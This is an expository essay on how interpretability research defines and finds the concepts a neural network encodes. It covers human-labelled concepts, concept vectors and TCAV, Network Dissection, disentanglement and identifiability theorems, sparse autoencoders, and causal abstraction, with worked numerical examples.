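# Defining the concepts a neural network encodes: labels, prototypes, symbolic surrogates, extracted features and interactions

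## What it means to say that a network encodes a concept

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function built from many layers of learned weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, so even the people who built the network find it hard to understand what it computes. Interpretability research tries to describe that computation in terms people can follow, often by naming concepts. For example, an explanation might say that a network labels a photograph "car" because units inside it respond to wheels, windows and a car body. There is no agreed definition of when such an explanation is true.

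A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The layer therefore computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the offsets, and σ is the fixed function. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer produces the output, such as one score per class. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the correct answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The vector h that a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. Researchers also call a single unit's entry in this vector the activation of that unit.

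*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example of how an activation might encode concepts. If the vector [2.0, −0.3] represents "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] represents "jump", the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. A direction in activation space that represents a concept in this way is a concept vector. The example assumes that concepts combine by addition and that the two vectors are already known. The activation alone does not determine the two vectors, because infinitely many other pairs have the same sum.

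*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a well-known finding by Chris Olah and colleagues that a network trained only to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, had formed internal representations of windows, wheels and car bodies as steps toward detecting cars. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. Somebody who claims that a network has the concept of a wheel therefore has to identify the vehicle and show that it stands for wheels rather than, for example, dark circles near the bottom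 of the picture.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language network along which sarcastic reviews score high and sincere ones low. That may mean that an observer can predict sarcasm from the activation, that pushing the activation along this direction makes the network's text more sarcastic, or that the network's classification of a review depends on this direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates these three claims for sentiment and notes that each needs its own test. People who report that a network "has" a concept often have evidence for the first claim but write as if they had evidence for the third.

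A philosopher may object that even the third falls short of having a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes concepts to be fairly stable, revisable representations with at least minimal connections in meaning to other concepts. One of his examples is the parrot Alex, which learned to tell sameness from difference in colour and shape. On this account, an animal has the concept of one colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and of properties of another kind that colours combine with. Boge grants networks "functional concept proxies", inner structures that function like concepts much of the time but fail in ways that reveal they are not concepts. Most technical work uses a less demanding notion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a concept as a "distinct,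 reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts.

### What examples leave open

The extension of a concept is the set of things it covers. Its meaning, as we use the term here, lies in the inferences that connect it to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal, has a head and four legs, and usually has fur. Two concepts can have the same extension but different meanings. In a standard example from philosophy, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" cover the same animals, but they differ in meaning because hearts and kidneys are different organs.

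Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, builds an argument on this distinction. The usual methods work with examples. Either a person supplies pictures that show the concept, or a person looks at pictures that activate a unit and decides what they have in common. Both approaches provide only part of an extension, which is compatible with many meanings. Using a fixed list of candidate labels adds another problem, which Räz takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. The best match may be wrong because the right answer was never on the list. Letting people interpret the pictures without a list avoids that problem but raises an older one, W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

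Suppose that every photograph labelled "wolf" also shows snow, and that the other photographs in the collection show neither. A unit is active for all the wolf pictures and silent for the rest. At least four rules describe it equally well:

| Rule | Wolf in snow (in the data) | Neither (in the data) | Wolf on grass (missing) | Snow, no wolf (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | active | silent | active | silent |
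| Snow | active | silent | silent | active |
| Wolf and snow | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Wolf or snow | active | silent | active | active |

The rules differ only in the last two columns, for which there are no pictures, so more photographs of the same kind do not help, however many there are. If a third attribute, such as fir trees in the background, varies together with the other two, there are eight possible combinations, the data still cover only two of them, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. The danger is also practical. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, lists the snow behind the animals among the shortcuts a network may use to tell huskies from wolves. He also warns that if basketballs are the only orange things in a set of examples that people chose deliberately, the resulting concept vector may represent the color orange.

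Photographs of a wolf on grass and of an empty snowfield can help show whether a network encodes wolves or snow. Räz grants that there is in principle no limit on the number and variety of examples. He also proposes looking for the same concept with several methods that fail in different ways, and building artificial datasets that label the intermediate parts as well as the classes. These steps rule out some possible meanings but not all, because each new picture separates only the descriptions that somebody has thought of separating. The remaining ambiguity matters because people deploy networks on pictures that researchers haven't tried, and descriptions that fit all the tested pictures might not all fit the new ones.

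Networks trained on scenes such as airfields and hangars have developed units that respond to airplanes, which neither class label mentions. Räz reads this as evidence that networks pick up relations between concepts, and he does not conclude that they have only extensions. He objects to the next step, in which a person looks at the unit and labels it "airplane".

### Whose concepts, and where they sit

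Freiesleben proposes a definition that experiments can test. Under this definition, a part of a network represents a concept if, first, it is active when instances of the concept appear and, second, removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary sums without it. The second condition is especially important because the wolf unit might meet the first under either name.

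Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He finds evidence both for and against the view that networks learn such concepts. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with good results, so the network must have learned more than accidents of its first dataset. This shows that the patterns it learned are general, but not that they are human concepts. Tests with human-labelled examples suggest that some of them are, such as the colours that count towards "fire engine". Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, suggest that others are not. For example, a little noise that no person would notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben follows other researchers in attributing part of this effect to fine textures that people ignore but that do predict the class in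 ordinary pictures. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones.

He is much more doubtful that a network keeps each concept in its own unit. In one image network, researchers could match up to 37 units with "airplane". When experimenters removed such units, the loss on the corresponding class averaged around 8 percent, but was 50 percent in one case. A small loss is good evidence that a concept isn't stored in a single unit, but weak evidence that it is absent, because the remaining units may still encode it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes this redundancy as one of two limits on identifying concepts from single neurons. The other is that one neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Räz mentions a neuron that responds to a mix of cats and cars.

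### Five tests for a definition

A proposed definition of "concept" can pass or fail on five counts:

- Few human choices. Two researchers who apply the definition to the same network without consulting each other should arrive at the same concepts.
- Faithfulness. The concepts should describe what the network computes, beyond agreeing with its outputs. Agreement of outputs on a stated set of inputs is called fidelity here, and an account that gets the inside quite wrong can have plenty of it.
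- A small number of concepts. A list of a million accurate items explains very little.
- Stability. The same concepts should turn up for similar inputs, and again in a network that engineers retrain from different starting weights.
- Intelligibility. A person should be able to grasp the concept and recognise a new instance.

A definition that does well on one criterion may do poorly on another. Human labels make concepts intelligible, since nobody collects examples of a concept they cannot name, but they also mean that people choose the concepts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, observe that methods which search without labels gain completeness but risk finding concepts that nobody can interpret. If Freiesleben is right about the textures, faithfulness and intelligibility also conflict, because a true account of such a network has to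 include items for which there is no word.

We can shorten a list of the concepts a network encodes by dropping weak effects, but then the list no longer accounts for everything the network does. We can also shorten it by merging entries, but then "cat or car" counts as one concept.

Stability across training runs is an imperfect test of whether a concept faithfully describes a network. Suppose one network relies on snow and a second, trained on the same photographs from different starting weights, relies on the shape of the ears. "Snow" is then unstable but still describes the first network faithfully. A stable concept can also be wrong. If a hundred networks all rely on snow because they learned from the same photographs, a researcher who calls the shared unit "wolf" mislabels it in every network. Landau and Keren (2026) make the general point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that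 similarity between several models' representations does not by itself warrant conclusions about what those models represent.

### Where a person's choice comes in

Anyone looking for the concept of a wheel in a network has to decide where to search. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits among the things that researchers call features, and attributes this loose usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The choice of where to search affects the result, because a search through single neurons will miss a concept that is spread over twenty of them.

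Then comes the data: which photographs, with what in the background. The snow and the orange basketballs enter at this point.

The third choice is the objective, the quantity that the search maximizes or minimizes. One popular technique generates an image that activates a given unit as strongly as possible. Freiesleben describes a unit for which three runs with slightly different starting images and objectives produced images in which people saw cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

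Most methods also need a threshold, because nearly everything in a network correlates a little with nearly everything else. One widely used method compares the image region that excites a unit with the region a person has marked for a concept. The two regions need to share only 4 percent of their combined area to count as a match, a figure that Freiesleben finds surprisingly low and unexplained. With a higher threshold, the method would find fewer concepts in the same network.

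The last choice is what to call the concept. Someone has to inspect the results and choose a name even when the search used no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, to be checked on examples that were not used to form it, including near misses. For the wolf unit, a near miss could be a dog in the snow.

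No formal definition of the concepts a DNN encodes is universally accepted, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*. They define concepts as interactions, which are sets of input variables that affect the output jointly. They do not claim that this definition fits human cognition exactly, and they argue that their analysis does not need it to. Researchers also disagree about whether people must be able to understand something for it to count as a concept. Lee and colleagues take a concept by default to be something that natural language can describe, and Räz does not count content that people cannot comprehend as a concept. Barez and colleagues, however, treat intelligibility as a property that only some concepts have.

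Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, one division of a network may suit someone who wants to control its outputs, while another may suit someone who wants to know why it generalises. If Williams and colleagues are right, every definition of a concept will depend on choices, and the most one can ask is that people who agree on the purpose and the settings get the same concepts from the same network.

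## Why activations and data do not settle the concepts by themselves

Several theorems show that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot avoid these choices by reading the concepts directly off the network's activations or its training data. The basic difficulty is that we can write the same activations in many coordinate systems, and the network's outputs do not determine which one to use.

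Suppose a layer produces the activation h and the next layer computes σ(Wh + b). If we replace every h by Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and replace the weights W by WR⁻¹, the next layer computes σ(WR⁻¹Rh + b) = σ(Wh + b), so the network's output stays the same for every input. But the individual numbers in the activation change, so someone who names concepts by looking at these numbers one at a time would find different concepts. Invertible nonlinear changes cause the same problem, although the next layer then needs an extra step to undo them.

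The original units may still be special, because σ acts on each of them separately. For example, if σ turns negative sums into zero, no unit has a negative activation, but a rotated coordinate may have one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the view that neurons are the natural axes the privileged bases hypothesis. They note that most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as single neurons with unusually large activations. An experiment covered in the next section also gives it some support, since fewer units match a human label after researchers rotate the axes. But neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars suggest that the units are at best an imperfect guide to the network's concepts.

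### Sparsity and the mix of data

Consider a layer with two units and three photographs. A photograph of a wheel gives the activation (1, 0), one of a window gives (0, 1), and one of a car, which has both, gives (1, 1). We can describe these points with the standard axes, or with axes rotated by 45 degrees, which point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1):

| Photograph | Activation | On the standard axes | Non-zero | On the rotated axes | Non-zero |
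|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 2 |
| Window | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2 |
| Car | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 and 0 | 1 |

Both descriptions reconstruct all three activations exactly, so fidelity is no reason to prefer either. The concepts are "wheel" and "window" on the standard axes, but something like "car parts" and "window rather than wheel" on the rotated axes.

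Researchers often break such ties by choosing the sparsest description, the one with the fewest non-zero coefficients, because they assume that any one input contains only a few of all the possible concepts. The standard axes need four non-zero coefficients and the rotated axes need five, so the concepts would be "wheel" and "window". But if the collection contains three photographs of cars instead of one, the standard axes need eight and the rotated axes only seven. With n photographs of cars, the totals are 2 + 2n and 4 + n, which are equal at n = 2. The choice of concepts therefore depends on the number of car photographs, even when the network stays the same.

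The result also depends on how one measures sparsity. Many methods minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, because this is easier to optimise than a count. With two photographs of cars, both pairs of axes have a count of six, but the sums are 6 for the standard axes and about 5.66 for the rotated ones. The number of vectors also matters. A dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations, may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. If we allow three vectors, one for each kind of photograph, every activation needs only one coefficient, so the count is lower than with either pair of axes. A dictionary with a separate vector for every activation would always have the lowest count, so the researcher also has to limit the dictionary's size.

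### Factors behind the data

With far more data than three kinds of photograph, we might discover the factors that vary in the world, such as an object's size and position, and take these as the concepts. Research on disentangled representations pursues this idea. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its numbers.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can disentangle the factors behind arbitrary data without labels or other assumptions. Their theorem states that, for two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

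The proof uses a rotation like the one above. Suppose that each picture in a collection shows one shape, whose size and horizontal position vary independently. Convert each of these to a percentile, and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve. A shape that is larger than 84 percent of the others and has a median position gets the values 1 and 0. Across the collection, these pairs of values form a cloud that looks the same from every direction, so rotating it by 45 degrees leaves its distribution unchanged. The rotation moves the point (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which converts back to the 76th percentile for both new factors.

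The new factors are as independent as size and position were, but each of them mixes the two. In symbols, f(z) = F⁻¹(N⁻¹(A·N(F(z)))), where F converts the factors to percentiles, N converts percentiles to normal values, and A is the rotation. F and N treat each factor separately, so all the mixing comes from A, and any orthogonal matrix without zero entries would also work. We can now sample the new factors, convert them back to size and position, and draw the picture. This second description of the collection produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the pictures therefore cannot distinguish the two descriptions, and a representation that is disentangled under one is entangled under the other. Even infinite data would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

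Locatello and colleagues note that the task may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method with suitable built-in preferences can exploit. They tested this by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used six methods and seven collections of simple images with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

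Some of the models scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without knowing the factors. When they took the settings that scored best on one data set and applied them to a different data set with a different score, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in only 54.9 percent of trials. These were small networks and toy images, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks, but the theorem doesn't depend on network size.

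An interpretability researcher has the network's weights as well as the data. The weights show which distinctions the network uses, but not how to divide those distinctions into concepts, because we can always change the coordinates and adjust the weights to match.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

A problem is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Locatello and colleagues recall an older result about independent component analysis, which shows that the factors are identifiable if they are independent, are not normally distributed, and combine as weighted sums to give the observations. The proof above suggests why this works. A cloud of normal values is round, so it looks the same after a rotation, but independent values spread evenly over an interval form a square, and its rotation is visible. The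 result fails if the mixing can be nonlinear, because one can then bend the square into a round cloud before rotating it. A researcher can at least test whether the components recovered from a trained network are independent, but concepts probably are not, since photographs with wheels usually show windows too.

Interventions can also break the symmetry. Repainting an object and changing nothing else alters one number in a description that has a coordinate for colour, but several in a rotated description. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover the true factors behind data and often their causal relations, mostly relies on data from such interventions. Engineers can produce this data by rendering images, but photographs collected from the internet rarely include the same scene with exactly one thing changed.

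Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need less than an intervention. They start with an unfiltered dataset and add several filtered ones, which they call environments. For example, one might keep only the photographs of dark red objects. Behind each photograph they assume a vector z of hidden variables, and they define a simple concept as a vector a whose inner product with z gives the concept's value, such as the intensity of red. The filter is noisy, so it favours photographs whose value is near the desired value b without excluding all others. If the noise is normal with variance s², filtering changes the logarithm of the density at z by

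−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2s² + constant.

This change depends on z only through the concept's value, so it reveals the direction a. Any two descriptions that fit all the datasets must agree on these quadratic expressions. Rajendran and colleagues prove that the descriptions can then differ only in the order, scale and zero point of the concepts, and in the coordinates of the hidden space. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one. For 5 concepts that is 7 datasets, even with 1,000 hidden variables, whereas most earlier results would require about 1,000.

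The conditions include that different hidden vectors produce different photographs, that the concept vectors are linearly independent, and that for any two concepts some filter involves the first without the second. Whoever collected the datasets can check the last condition. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts each filter used. But it can only recover concepts that a person or process has already used to filter the data, so the choice of filters determines which concepts it can find.

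For language models, even this check is unavailable, because nobody has divided their training text into known environments. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the text is diverse enough to essentially satisfy their core assumptions, and they assume that a model already encodes truthfulness linearly. On this basis, they adjusted the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and raised its accuracy from 25.7 to 29.5 percent on questions that test truthfulness. The best earlier variant they tested reached 28.8 percent. This is evidence that the direction they used helps steer the model, but it does not test whether truthfulness is identifiable.

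Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, address language models more directly. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Liu and colleagues assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. They then show that the model's final activation f(x) for a text x is approximately

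f(x) ≈ A·p(x) + b,

where p(x) lists the logarithm of the probability, given x, of every possible combination of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts.

This supports the common observation that directions in activation space correspond to concepts. However, A mixes the entries of p(x), and the theorem gives no way to separate them. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are 2²⁷ (about 134 million) combinations, far more than the number of entries in an activation, so A has no inverse. Liu and colleagues leave extracting the probabilities of individual concepts to future work.

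One of their conditions requires enough tokens whose output weights differ in linearly independent ways, which is easy to check from a trained network's weights. The other conditions are about the hidden concepts themselves, so checking them would require already knowing the concepts. For example, the text and next token together should almost determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the concepts should vary little between certain tokens. The derivation also assumes that training has found the true next-token probabilities, which no finite training run does exactly.

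Liu and colleagues therefore tested a consequence of the theorem instead. For 27 binary concepts, they took pairs of texts that differ in one concept, computed the difference in activations, and trained a linear classifier for each concept. In several families of models, each classifier's weights lined up with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. Some alignment was expected, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs, and the weights of a classifier that separates two groups tend to point from one group to the other. The small overlap between different concepts is more informative, but people had chosen all 27 concepts.

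Sparsity can also help, under stricter conditions than in the wheel and window example. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers concepts whose values form a curve or surface inside a k-dimensional subspace. Suppose that k dictionary vectors span this subspace and that reconstruction is good. Suppose also that all dictionary vectors have length one, and that the inner product of any two different ones is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. Then an ideal sparse method will use the same k vectors for every point of the concept.

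For k = 2 the limit is 1/3. The dictionary with three vectors for wheel, window and car violates it, since the car vector has an inner product of 0.71 with each of the others. The standard axes and the rotated axes both satisfy it, because each pair is perpendicular and spans the plane. So the theorem can guarantee that a method finds the right plane, but it does not distinguish between the two pairs of concepts within it. The inner products in a trained SAE's dictionary are easy to compute. It is harder to check whether some of its vectors span the right subspace, because one has to know the subspace first, and a trained SAE may also fall short of the ideal method in the theorem.

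Bhalla and colleagues found in a Llama model that the activations for the days of the week lie on a ring. Two axes that span the ring's plane can describe it, and so can a larger group of vectors that each cover one stretch of it. They suggest that having several equally valid descriptions may explain part of the instability of trained SAEs, which a later section discusses. Much of the theory of identifiability also assumes a different setting from that of SAEs. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that SAE dictionaries contain far more concepts than the activations have dimensions, unlike the settings of most methods in causal representation learning. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues does not cover such dictionaries either, because it requires linearly independent concept vectors, and a space of d dimensions has room for at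 most d of them.

### When the map may be arbitrarily complex

Freiesleben's definition in the previous section requires that altering a part of the network changes the concept's effect on the prediction. Such tests seem stronger than looking at activations, and researchers have developed them into a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate values and looks for a map from the network's activations to those values. If changing a value in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the activation always lead to the same output, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

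Sutter and colleagues use a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. To test it, the researchers run the network on a second text where the order is different. They use an invertible map to express the activations from both texts in new coordinates, copy the coordinates that represent the order from the second activation into the first, convert the result back and let the network continue. The network should now output the other name. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

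Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, for interventions that copy values from other inputs. They make five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
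- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's values.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activation still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. Since every output is reachable, the map can then return an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. Much of this is easy to check, at least approximately, by measuring whether the network solves the task and looking for inputs whose activations coincide. Sutter and colleagues also show that before training, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) almost surely give different inputs different activations, if rounding is ignored. The assumptions are plausible, and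 they make the test uninformative.

The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, they reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The non-linear map seems to have learned to solve the task itself.

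In a smaller experiment, a three-layer network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the pairs matched, meaning that both contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. With linear maps, accuracy for the intermediate value "the first pair is equal" dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network uses this value early. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network uses the value. For another algorithm, which copies the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small.

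Allowing only linear maps, the obvious remedy, assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, which is part of what one would like to find out. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards this assumption but admit that they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task. Testing whether a map generalises is a more promising check. The non-linear maps had low accuracy on texts with names absent from their training data. The theorem does not rule out a map that passes this test, but one that fails it has probably memorised names rather than found how the network represents their order.

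## Concepts taken from human labels

One way to avoid the problem of choosing coordinates is to fix the concepts first and then look for them in the network. A person defines each of these labelled concepts with a word and a set of examples, then measures which part of the network matches it. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) notes that such concepts generally require extra human-annotated data. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) notes that the choice of concepts also depends on the task. Several experiments show that the results depend strongly on the words and pictures people supply.

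### Matching single units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared individual units with labelled regions of pictures. They studied convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in a picture and so produces a small map of activations. The labels came from Broden, a collection that they assembled from five existing datasets. It covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method scores each pair of unit and label as follows:

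1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the region M where the activation reaches the threshold.
3. Compare M with the labelled region L by computing the intersection over union, |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|. This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with each number summed over the dataset.
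4. Call the unit a detector for the label if the ratio exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, keep the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 3,000 pixels, and 200 pixels belong to both. The ratio is 200/3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 80 percent of its active area shows something else. Conversely, a unit that is active only on sky can fail to count as a sky detector. If sky covers 15 percent of all pixels and the activation threshold limits the unit's active area to about 0.5 percent of all pixels, the ratio is only about 0.5/15, or 0.033. This may be one reason for the low cut-off, which Freiesleben found unexplained.

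Bau and colleagues report that using other cut-offs changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for deciding whether a network has a particular concept.

They also showed raters the 15 pictures that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns these units respond to. One unit in a later layer was labeled "crosswalk" by the method and "horizontal lines" by a person, and the pictures fit both.

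Bau and colleagues tested whether units are better axes than other directions by multiplying the activations of that last layer's 256 units by a random rotation matrix, which need not change the network's outputs. The number of different labels with a detector fell by 80 percent. It should have stayed about the same if most directions in activation space matched some concept. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. So single units match human labels much better than random directions do.

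*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work by Fong and Vedaldi in which weighted combinations of units represented labelled concepts better than single units did. It also describes how Mu and colleagues increased the overlap ratio by matching units to logical combinations of labels, such as "(water or river) and not blue". Some of that increase may come from having more candidate descriptions to search, which gives more chances of a good match.

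A unit can be active for nearly every picture of its labelled concept and still be a poor detector. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often labelled units are active for other pictures. They studied 64 units in a scene classifier, using labels from an automated search through about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia:

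| Label and units | Active on pictures of the label | Active on other pictures | Above 20 percent of maximum on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, unit 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Skyscraper, unit 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| Skyscraper, units 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |

Requiring three units to be active at once removes many of the false alarms, which suggests that the network spreads information about skyscrapers over several units. The percentages for other pictures, which Dalal and colleagues call error margins, don't measure the share of a unit's detections that are wrong, because that share also depends on how common the concept is. For a unit labelled "buffet", 12.4 percent of the pictures without a buffet exceed the 20 percent level, and they take this to mean that at most about 12.4 percent of the unit's detections are wrong. But if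 ten of 1,000 pictures show a buffet, about 123 of the others would activate the unit at this level, so over 90 percent of its detections would be wrong.

### Testing with concept vectors

If a network spreads a concept over many units, one can look for a direction in its activations instead of a single unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which finds such a direction and measures whether it affects the network's output.

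To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activation h that each produces in a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a vector v and a number b such that, as far as possible, v·h + b is positive for the striped pictures and negative for the random ones. The vector v is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept vector for "striped".

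Now let s(h) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation. The directional derivative measures how fast this score changes as the activation moves along v:

D = lim (s(h + εv) − s(h)) / ε = ∇s(h)·v, as ε approaches 0.

The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each unit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which D is positive.

Suppose the layer has two units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The table gives invented gradients for five zebra pictures. The last column uses a slightly different concept vector, (0.28, 0.96), which might have resulted from training the classifier with other random pictures.

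| Picture | Gradient | D for (0.6, 0.8) | D for (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.50 | −0.82 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive for the original vector, so its TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. The other vector's score is 3/5 = 0.6, although the two vectors are only 21 degrees apart. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so picture 5 counts as much as picture 1. If the class score is a linear function of the activation, as it usually is in the last hidden layer, the gradient is the same for every picture. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, even if the concept's effect is tiny.

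Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In two popular image classifiers, many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras. Kim and colleagues also used a vector built from pictures labelled "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three showed pinstripes. The vector may therefore represent business clothes as much as executives, and a significance test can't show which description is right.

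TCAV provides stronger evidence than a match between a unit and a label because it tests whether changing the activation would change the output. But the change is along v, whatever v represents, and there may be no picture that produces the resulting activation.

### How much the examples decide

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to 123 units of a scene classifier, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal. Both served as probe datasets, which are the labelled images used to examine a trained network. The two datasets produced very different labels for 60 of the units. For example, unit 239 was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The overlap ratio for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04, which suggests that such units don't respond to both concepts.

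Concept vectors depended on the dataset too. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers for 32 concepts on each dataset. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the classifiers ranked the one with the concept higher about 92 percent of the time on ADE20k and 88 percent on Pascal. Yet the average cosine between the two datasets' vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. For "rock", the cosine was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that differences in content are responsible, since dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k. They recommend probe datasets that resemble the network's training data, though several datasets might meet that criterion.

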